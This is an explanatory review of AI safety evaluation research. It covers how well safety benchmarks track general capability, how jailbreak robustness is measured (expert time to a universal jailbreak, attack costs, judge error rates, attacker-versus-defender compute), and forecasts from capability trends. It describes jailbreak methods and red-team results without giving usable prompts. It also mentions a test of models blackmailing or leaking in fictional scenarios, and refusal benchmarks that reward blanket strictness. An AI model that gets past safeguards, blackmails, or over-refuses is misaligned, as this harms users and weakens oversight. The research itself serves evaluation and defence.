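| Test | Source of the difficulty | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | people wrote examples that fooled the models of the time | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| AdvGLUE | typos and rewording chosen to fool older models | 0.66 | 0.69 |
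| AdvGLUE++ | stronger word changes, chosen to fool early chat models | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified | 0.98 | not reported |
| Human jailbreaks | prompts that people wrote and shared | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| TAP | prompts that another language model refined | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| GCG | strings of text found by a gradient search | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| PGD on ImageNet | pixel changes of up to 8/255 | −0.42 | not reported |

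ANLI and ImageNet-A are fixed sets of examples that particular older models got wrong. The examples are not adapted to attack newer models, so for those models they are just hard examples. AdvGLUE has a natural control because its questions are altered versions of questions from GLUE, an ordinary language benchmark. Scores on the original questions had a correlation of 0.62 with capability, and scores on the attacked versions had a correlation of 0.66, so the attacks did not separate robustness from general ability.

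Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on fixed test sets track capability more than scores against attacks that adapt to the model. That fits PGD, which computes a new attack for each network, but it fits the jailbreaks less well, because the researchers reused prompts developed on other models. A more likely explanation is that a model must work out the right answer to pass ANLI but can resist a jailbreak just by declining, which a weak model can learn to do. Even without a jailbreak, scores on harmful requests had a correlation of only −0.18 with capability among chat models.

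Base models have not been trained to refuse requests. Among them, the correlation between capability and safety scores was −0.66 on plain requests and between −0.62 and −0.79 on jailbreaks. The weakest models probably looked safe because they could not write a useful answer to a harmful request.

Differences in format may also explain part of the gap between ANLI and the jailbreak tests, since ANLI scores labels and the jailbreak tests score free text. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings of 53 models across dozens of benchmarks. Agreement between two benchmarks was better predicted by whether both used a language model as judge than by whether they were meant to measure the same thing. One multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the other refusal tests.

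The negative signs deserve less weight than the gap. With 26 models, chance is an unlikely explanation only for rank correlations above about 0.39 or below about -0.39. The correlations for GCG and human jailbreaks fall between those values. They show that capability gave little protection, not that more capable chat models are easier to jailbreak.

The weakness of the PGD result is its choice of networks. They are a different set from those in the ImageNet-A result, and 52 of the 64 listed are versions of four designs, mostly trained against attacks of varying strength. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy but lowers ordinary accuracy, so this choice of networks could produce a negative correlation by itself. Among RobustBench's six record holders, extra data and computing power improved both kinds of accuracy, and the rank correlation between them is 1.

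### Working on what scale does not solve

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarizes these results and draws practical advice from them. Its title refers to an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that methods that make good use of growing computing power tend to overtake those that do not. The researchers argue that if a safety property improves with scale, it will become less of a problem anyway, so safety researchers should work on the properties that do not improve. They add that safety research may get only a small share of computing power once AI automates AI research, and that using that share to make models smarter would be a mistake.

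"Safetywashing" recommends that every new safety benchmark be published with the correlation between its scores and models' general capabilities, and that designers aim for a low correlation. This advice applies to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on, not to diagnostic tests, which check whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

Researchers could instead keep the existing benchmarks and subtract the effect of capability, as effective robustness does for ordinary accuracy. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would stick with this, because early work on corruption robustness included measures that controlled for ordinary accuracy, but later papers gradually returned to scores that did not.

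The researchers do not dispute that a property can matter a great deal even if it tracks capability. A model that gives correct medical advice, for example, prevents harm whatever made it correct. Their claim is about where additional safety work does the most good, and it depends on the trend continuing, the improvement arriving before the harm, and the benchmark measuring the property it is meant to represent. adamk and colleagues concede that a test may correlate with capability because it misses the ways in which the property could diverge from capability. TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.81 suggests that better models will repeat fewer misconceptions, but this is weak evidence that they will be honest when they have something to gain from deceiving people.

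A high correlation also leaves room for differences between models. At a correlation of 0.8, capability accounts for 64 percent of the variation in safety ranks. A reader of the summary pointed out that the spread of scores matters too. If five models scored 90.1, 90.2, 90.3, 90.4 and 90.5 percent in order of capability, the correlation would be perfect, but the gain would be too small for a company to advertise. One of the researchers agreed that the spread would have made this point more clearly than the slope they had used.

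### Which models are in the sample

Another reader, shash42, objected that the correlations reflect the history of AI more than the properties of the benchmarks. Newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training, so capability and safety scores can rise together without one causing the other. Suppose one company's three models, from least to most capable, score 32, 30 and 31 on a safety test, and a later company's three stronger models, in the same order, score 62, 60 and 61. The rank correlation between capability and safety score is 0.66 across all six models, but −0.5 within each company.

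Later studies found similar patterns. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often where MMLU scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.47, but the correlation shrank to −0.03 after removing each model's and each language's average. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that, among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 on a test of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, and 0.26 on jailbreaks. Models from different developers often had similar capability scores but different safety scores.

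The same reader noted that if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation could turn positive even if the test stayed the same. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include.

adamk replied that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for future models. He called them a starting point for working out which problems will persist, and thought the method works best among models trained with similar techniques. The ideal, he and his colleagues write, is to find training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. On that view, a high correlation can be a sign that earlier safety work succeeded. Independence from capability is then a guide to choosing the next problem, and a good benchmark could lose it once someone finds a solution.

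### When a low correlation is noise

A benchmark that assigned scores by coin toss would have a near-zero correlation with capability. Random error weakens any correlation, roughly by the formula *observed = true × √reliability*, where reliability is the share of the variation in safety scores that is not due to error. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliability is 0.2, the observed correlation is about 0.36, which Ren and colleagues would call low. They acknowledge that a low correlation does not indicate whether a benchmark is good.

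Small samples add to the problem. Wang and colleagues at first found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety benchmarks across seven models and interpreted it as a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

One check is whether tests of the same property agree. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimated models' abilities on eight safety benchmarks. Two tests of refusing harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89 across 134 models, so they clearly measure something stable. But both correlated at about −0.7 with a test that rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. This suggests that they largely measure strictness, and a model can score well on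 them by refusing more of everything. A score can therefore be reliable and independent of capability and still measure safety poorly.

A single factor explained only 47 percent of the variation across the eight benchmarks, while three factors, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 percent. Averaging the eight scores would hide the trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much.

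### Newer models

Desai and colleagues came closest to repeating the original study. They collected 56 benchmarks, then dropped four that no longer separated models and four that gave unreliable rankings, leaving 48. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to each other, though the relationship was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of refusal and over-refusal were the exceptions. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

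The apparent disagreement over bias between Desai and colleagues and *Safetywashing* depends largely on the version of the test. BBQ asks questions such as which of two people is strong, and the text gives the answer in one version but not in the ambiguous one. *Safetywashing* found mostly low correlations between bias scores and capability, but a correlation of 0.77 for the BBQ version that gives the answer. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over both versions and found that it tracked reasoning tests more closely than it tracked other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

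In the 2024 summary, adamk and colleagues predicted that sycophancy would become more closely tied to scale as models improved, as TruthfulQA had. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) offers slight support for this from Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash (1.94 against 1.71). In generation 3.0, Pro was less sycophantic than Flash (1.46 against 1.53). These results cover only one company's family of models, and the gap in generation 3.0 is small.

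The capability component is still strong, accounting for 79 percent of the variation across 12 benchmarks in *One Capability or Many?* (2026). According to the paper, scores on all 12 rise steeply with release date, so the component could represent one general ability or several that improved over the same years. If it represents several, a correlation with "capability" is partly a correlation with time, and so with everything else developers changed, including safety training.

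In most tests of harmful behaviour, safety is still only weakly linked to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety scores and Chatbot Arena ratings. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about applying human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 among 21 models to 0.34 after they added 20 newer ones, but the change could be due to chance.

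Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' safeguards by attacking them. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' capability, measured by GPQA score, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into building and testing them. Anyone forecasting resistance to attack would therefore have to predict that effort, which they can't do from a capability trend.

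## Language models under deliberate attack

The safeguards on some leading language models have become much harder to break since 2024, although by the end of 2025 AISI's experts had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested. Progress is harder to measure for language models than for image classifiers, whose labels are either right or wrong. A language model can refuse, answer in part or give a confident but nonsensical answer, and someone has to decide which of these counts as a failure.

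### Requests, budgets and judges

To measure a language model's robustness, a tester needs a set of requests that the model should refuse, a limit on the attacker's effort, and a judge to decide whether the model complied with each request. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes. Careful testers leave out requests that the model already answers without any attack, since the attack didn't cause those failures.

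An attack's success rate means little unless we know how many attempts or messages the attacker was allowed. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of working, an attacker who makes *k* attempts succeeds at least once with probability *1 − 0.99^k*, which is 63 percent for 100 attempts and over 99 percent for 500. *Proprietary Problems*, a report by Cisco, which sells security products, compares attacks in a single message with attacks over a whole conversation. Single messages succeeded 2.19 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74 percent against GPT-5.4, so the two models looked about equally safe. Over whole conversations, the rates were 11.16 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68 percent for GPT-5.4. However, three Amazon models resisted conversations more often than single messages.

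A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers. The index gives more weight to refusals. If refusals counted double, for example, a model that refused everything would score 67, and a model that correctly handled 90 percent of each kind of request would score 90.

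### How often the judge is wrong

Most testers now use another language model as the judge, because people are too slow to read hundreds of thousands of answers. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They tested leading models for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, using 360 requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. GPT-5.4-mini scored each answer from 0 to 1 for compliance, for relevance to the request, and for how many of the expected harmful details it contained. An attack counted as successful only if the answer scored at least 0.75 for compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 for details.

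Staff also labelled 600 answers by hand, and the automatic verdict agreed with them 89.0 percent of the time. The judge reported a success for 2.3 percent of the attacks that had really failed, and missed 23.6 percent of those that had worked. If *t* is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

*0.764t + 0.023(1 − t)*

A true rate of 50 percent would therefore appear as about 39 percent.

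These errors matter most near a threshold. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one area. At the judge's average error rates, a jailbreak would have to work about 98 percent of the time to score 75 percent. In biology, where the judge missed 33 percent of successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67 percent. The team still found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for one model, Grok 4.3, so the judge probably misses fewer successes when an attack is strong. Even so, their counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

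*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes other flaws in automatic judges. Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack can also fool the judge as well as the model. And if a developer filters answers with the same model that later acts as judge, the defence is guaranteed a perfect score, because the filter has already removed every answer the judge would flag. Human judges have limits too: the staff who labelled FAR.AI's answers were experts in attacking models, not in weapons, so they could check that an answer was specific and on topic but not that its instructions would work.

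### Model size and the attacker's computing power

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) avoided most of these problems in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by turning language models into classifiers. They used two families of open models: Pythia, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the newer Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion. Pythia is weak by current standards, but its developers trained ten sizes in the same way on the same data, which makes the effect of size easier to isolate.

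Six tasks had definite answers. The models had to recognise spam, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two replies, check whether two passwords matched, and say which of two words was longer. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models would answer harmful questions, with GPT-4o as judge. Each attack added a short string of text to the input. One attack used a random string, and two others searched for a string that would change the model's answer.

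Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, a search attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help on film reviews and harmless replies but not on spam. Larger models were consistently better at refusing harmful questions. Howe and colleagues attributed this to the chat models' safety training, which the classifiers had not received.

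The attacker's computing power had a much more regular effect. For every attack and both families, success rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation. A tester can therefore use short attacks to estimate how a model would do against longer ones of the same kind. It also means that a model that resists today's attacks may fail once attackers can run them for longer. Larger models usually take more computation to attack, partly because each step of the search involves running the model.

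Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against attacks. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power overall because each round used more of it.

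The protection carried over to some new attacks. Models trained against the stronger search attack also resisted the weaker one. When the attacker moved the added text from the very end of the input to slightly earlier, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model was reliably protected when the text came at the beginning.

### When both sides double their spending

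To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues asked how much computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2 percent of the time against a model that has had a given amount of adversarial training. With both quantities on logarithmic scales, the results for each Pythia model on the spam task fell roughly on a straight line. Such a line corresponds to the formula

*A = kD^s*

where *D* is the defender's computing power, *A* is the attacker's, *s* is the slope of the line and *k* is a constant for that size of model.

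If the slope is 1 and both sides double their computing power, the attack success rate stays at 2 percent. Every slope in the study was below 1. At a slope of 0.5, for example, when the defender doubles its computing power, the attacker needs only 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much as before to keep succeeding 2 percent of the time. If the attacker also doubles, the success rate rises. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times as much computing power as at the start, while the attacker needs only 32 times as much to keep the success rate at 2 percent.

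Larger models had a higher *k*, so the same amount of defensive training forced the attacker to spend more. Howe and colleagues conclude that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if models keep growing and this trend continues. In the example, the two sides would stay level if each doubling of the defender's spending also paid for a larger model that raised *k* by 41 percent. If *k* rose by only 20 percent, the attacker would have to spend only 1.7 times as much for each doubling by the defender, and would still gain ground.

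An attack can still take a lot of compute when the slope is below 1. Howe and colleagues ran a separate search for every example, so their attacker needs more compute for each message, while a defender trains the model once. The slopes also come from fairly small classifiers with a single defence. Companies add filters that screen inputs and outputs, and they spend heavily on finding weaknesses before attackers do. According to *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's safety documentation for the model of that name, the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours, about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Without a comparable figure for attackers, we can't tell from this which side is gaining.

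### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, measures an attacker's effort by the working time an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. AISI uses this term for an attack that works across a range of malicious requests and gets answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

In its 2025 trends report, AISI compares two leading systems released six months apart, both with safeguards against helping with biological weapons. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI attributes the increase to better safety training, separate programs that monitor conversations as they happen, and companies' efforts to find and fix universal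 jailbreaks quickly.

The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations, but the comparison covers only two unnamed systems and one of the most heavily defended kinds of misuse. AISI does not say whether the same company made both systems.

The differences between systems at any one time are almost as large. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the red team, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. Models with public weights have improved much less, because an attacker can remove their safeguards directly. A forecaster who compared an early model's biology safeguards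 with a later model's other safeguards could easily have found no progress.

### Cost to break and percentage robust

RobustBench fixes the attacker's budget and reports how often the attack fails. AISI's measure fixes the result, a jailbreak that works reliably, and reports how much effort it took. The two can give very different results for the same change. Suppose that model A always breaks after 10 minutes of expert work and model B always breaks after seven hours. With a five-minute limit, both models would score 100 percent for robustness. With a one-hour limit, A would score zero and B 100 percent, and with a ten-hour limit both would score zero. All three tests would be accurate, but only the one-hour test would show the improvement from A to B.

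The effort needed to break a model has no upper limit, so it can keep rising after a percentage has reached 0 or 100. It also relates more directly to how many people could carry out an attack. But it depends on the attacker as well as the model. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says that his team has become more sophisticated each time defenders have improved. The fortyfold increase from 10 minutes to seven hours could therefore understate how much the safeguards improved. But the 10 minutes for the earlier system exclude the time someone else had spent discovering the public attack, so the fortyfold figure partly compares reusing an attack with inventing one. The effort needed can also fall suddenly, because once someone publishes a new jailbreak, the next attacker needs only minutes unless the company fixes the weakness.

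Two measurements can show that a large change happened, but not that it will continue. An exponential curve fits any two points exactly, so there is no way to estimate the error. A fortyfold rise in six months implies a doubling about every five weeks. If that rate continued, the time would reach about 290 hours after another six months and about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work, after a year.

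The next public figure was far lower. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), published in May, describes what appears to be the same test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The lower figure does not prove that progress stopped, because it concerns hacking, which had been less well defended than biology. The three data points suggest that strong safeguards can turn minutes of expert work into hours. However, they are too few to give a growth rate and cover different systems and kinds of misuse, and AISI warns against reading its report as a forecast.

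### Prices in dollars

For FAR.AI's tests in June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues collected 67 known attack techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them in 1,000 random ways. An experienced attacker chose another 500 combinations. The team then estimated the cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
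|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, not an observed price. If 0.3 percent of possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still include no working combination about 5 percent of the time. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) stresses that the dollar figures assume an attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and that finding no universal jailbreak in this test does not certify a model as secure.

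The test also leaves out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's answers and which are often the most effective against strong safeguards. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with either set of combinations, although AISI's experts had already found one in six hours. OpenAI's updates may explain part of the difference, but finding no jailbreak with a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence about what a determined expert could do.

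Newer models were not always safer. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks that the expert's combinations produced fell from ten to zero in biology but stayed about the same or rose in the other four areas. Attackers can also choose which model to use, so progress at the two best-defended companies does little to stop someone who can get similar help from a model that costs $58 to break.

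### Whether vague goals explain slow progress

Two position papers from 2025 argue that research on attacks against language models may repeat the failures of earlier research on images. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work could produce little meaningful progress, because the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Unlike the pixel changes in RobustBench, an attack on a language model can be any text, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Text changes in discrete steps, which makes the gradient methods that work on images much less effective. People still find better attacks than automatic searches do. Companies also update their models without notice, so researchers often can't repeat one another's tests.

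Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) make a similar diagnosis in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They object to benchmarks that combine unrelated harms in one score. Some benchmarks, for example, count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure even for models whose developers never tried to prevent it, which confuses a design choice with a lack of robustness. They also point out that a basic check used for image classifiers no longer works for language models. On images, an attack with no limits should always succeed, so if a defence survived one, the test was faulty. Automatic attacks on language models often fail even against undefended models, so a low attack success rate may only mean that the attack was poor. Later researchers broke more than 50 published defences for image classifiers, but Schwinn and colleagues doubt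 that outsiders will check language models as thoroughly, because the work costs far more.

Rando and colleagues want each paper to state whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. A demonstration that a widely used product is unsafe can be valuable even if "unsafe" is loosely defined, but scientific work should use formal problems on which researchers can measure progress. Schwinn and colleagues propose specific changes:

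- simple datasets, such as instructions to use slurs, where a program can detect success without a judge
- artificial targets, such as a model trained to reveal a key only in response to a hidden input, so that researchers know a successful attack exists
- open models, or commercial versions that stay fixed for a guaranteed period
- shared leaderboards with standard attacks

The evidence from 2026 supports their worry about weak attacks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8 percent of FAR.AI's random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46 percent of the combinations an expert chose. FAR.AI's leaderboard also adopts some of the remedies: it uses a standard set of attacks, reports results separately for each kind of harm and publishes its judge's error rates. But it still tests commercial products that can change at any time.

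The claim that vague goals hold back progress is less convincing. Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow even though robustness there has an exact definition. Defending chatbots is a loosely defined problem, yet AISI found that the effort needed to break their safeguards rose fortyfold in six months. A likely reason is that companies can keep a chatbot's weights secret, screen messages with separate filters and fix weaknesses as people report them, all of which RobustBench rules out. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that filters work better on text than on images, because a filter can examine the meaning of a request and its answer. Clearer goals would make such progress easier to verify, but not necessarily faster.

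Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they argue that the worst case has barely improved. AISI's measure is closer to a worst case than an average success rate, because its experts keep attacking until they succeed. By that measure the worst case did improve, although the better of the two systems still failed within a working day. Rando and colleagues also object that layers of secret defences prevent outsiders from testing a system rigorously. A model may take longer to break because its safeguards are stronger or only because its weaknesses are harder to find from outside, and telling which would require access that companies seldom give.

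## Extrapolating capability trends

Forecasters of general capability have much more data than the three measurements available for jailbreak resistance. Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one index, and METR measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Both measures have risen fairly steadily for years, but growth appears to have sped up around 2024. By mid-2026, the best models were near or beyond the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

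### Why a single benchmark extrapolates badly

Benchmark scores range from 0 to 100 percent. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an article about a research paper of the same name, points out that bad and extremely bad models both score 0 on a hard test, while good and extremely good models both score 100. The test can distinguish models only when their scores fall between these limits, and models now pass through that range quickly.

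If benchmark scores follow a logistic curve, steady growth in ability looks like progress that starts late, surges and then stalls. Let *x* be a model's ability minus the difficulty of the test, and let the score be *1/(1 + e^(−x))*. If *x* starts at −4 and ability rises by two units every year, the scores in five successive years are 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. A straight line through the first two scores predicts 22 percent for the third year, which is 28 points too low. A line through the third and fourth predicts 126 percent for the fifth.

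Fitting a logistic curve instead of a straight line helps only if scores near 0 and 100 percent are precise. On a logistic curve, going from 1 to 2 percent takes as much improvement as going from 50 to 67 percent. On a test of 100 questions, the first change is a single question, which a model could get right by luck. Near the top, errors in the answer key can make scores level off below 100 percent, and a forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100 percent will mistake this for a slowdown in AI.

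### Joining benchmarks into one scale

One remedy is to link many tests, so that a harder one takes over when an easier one saturates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with the formula

*score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))*

Here *σ* is the logistic curve above, *C_m* is the capability of model *m* and *D_b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope *α_b* depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are about equally hard, the slope is steep and scores rise from low to high over a small range of capability.

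The scale depends on models that have taken more than one test. Here is an invented example in which every slope is 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0:

| Model | Easy test, % | Medium test, % | Hard test, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73 | 50 | – |
| B | – | 73 | 50 |
| C | – | – | 73 |

A score of 73 percent means that a model is one unit above the test's difficulty, so A has a capability of 1. A scores 50 percent on the medium test, so that test has a difficulty of 1. The same reasoning gives B a capability of 2, the hard test a difficulty of 2 and C a capability of 3. A and C are two units apart, although they were never given the same test, and the formula predicts that C would score 95 percent on the easy one.

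With real data the slopes are unknown too, so a program adjusts all the numbers together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so they gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65.

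The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same method to data that Epoch AI keeps updating, and rescales the numbers to make them easier to read.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an objection that applies to any such index. Benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how far apart they are, and a claim that progress is speeding up requires those distances. Ho and colleagues get distances by assuming that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. A different curve could keep the models in the same order but stretch parts of the scale, which would bend a straight trend. Their scale has some outside support, because it predicts METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks do.

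### The forecast for October 2028

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best available model rose by 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending this trend for three more years adds 1.65 units and brings it to about 4.4 in October 2028.

A capability of 4.4 means little by itself, so the researchers converted it into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. For models with both measurements, they fitted

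*time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)*

The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours and accounts for 85 percent of the variation between models (on a logarithmic scale). The forecast for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide because small differences in growth accumulate. The ends of the growth rate's interval differ by 0.22 units a year, or 0.66 units after three years, which changes the horizon by a factor of *e^(3.69 × 0.66)*, or about 11.

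Even that interval assumes a single trend. Ho and colleagues also fitted two connected straight lines, using a program to find where they met. The break fell in April 2024, with capability growing by 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. Over the next three years, capability would rise by 1.1 units at the earlier rate and 2.1 at the later one. By the formula above, the time horizons would differ about 40-fold, so which years are extrapolated matters more than the uncertainty within the fitted trend.

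The break is uncertain. When the researchers ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38 percent of the time on average. They recommend using the procedure as an alarm that calls for further investigation. They also found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year, probably because it predated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

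Ho and colleagues call their 2028 forecast naive because it ignores the causes of the trend. Slower growth in computing power could bend it down, and AI systems that speed up AI research could bend it up. They also list weaknesses in the scale:

- A single number hides specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involves images.
- The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have scored well on them yet.
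- The choice of benchmarks affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts from the difficulty of tasks for people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one and four hours give two hours.
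2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve can be written

*p(t) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))*

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the time horizon and *β* shows how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is two hours and *β* is 0.7. The agent would then succeed on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon would be only half an hour, which is why a forecast has to specify the success rate.

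The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do half of everything a person does in two hours. The contractors were new to each problem, and an employee who knows a project might finish the same work much sooner. Success also varies greatly between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

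In March 2025, METR found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the tasks and recalculated the trend. The last column below shows the horizon each new doubling time would imply one year after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours.

| Models included | Doubling time with old tasks, days | Doubling time with new tasks, days | Predicted horizon after one year, hours |
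|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 | 19 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 | 37 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 93 |

The choice of starting year changes the forecast almost fivefold, and the choice of tasks also matters. When METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because estimates rose for recent models and fell for old ones, the trend since 2023 became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, but considers the new collection better overall.

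### Too few long tasks

A time horizon is most reliable when the collection has many tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. The January 2026 version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours.

Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, whereas extrapolating from the three doubling times would have given about 7 to 10. Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, did not take the 12-hour figure literally because there were so few long tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, so one more success raises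 the success rate on those tasks by 20 points.

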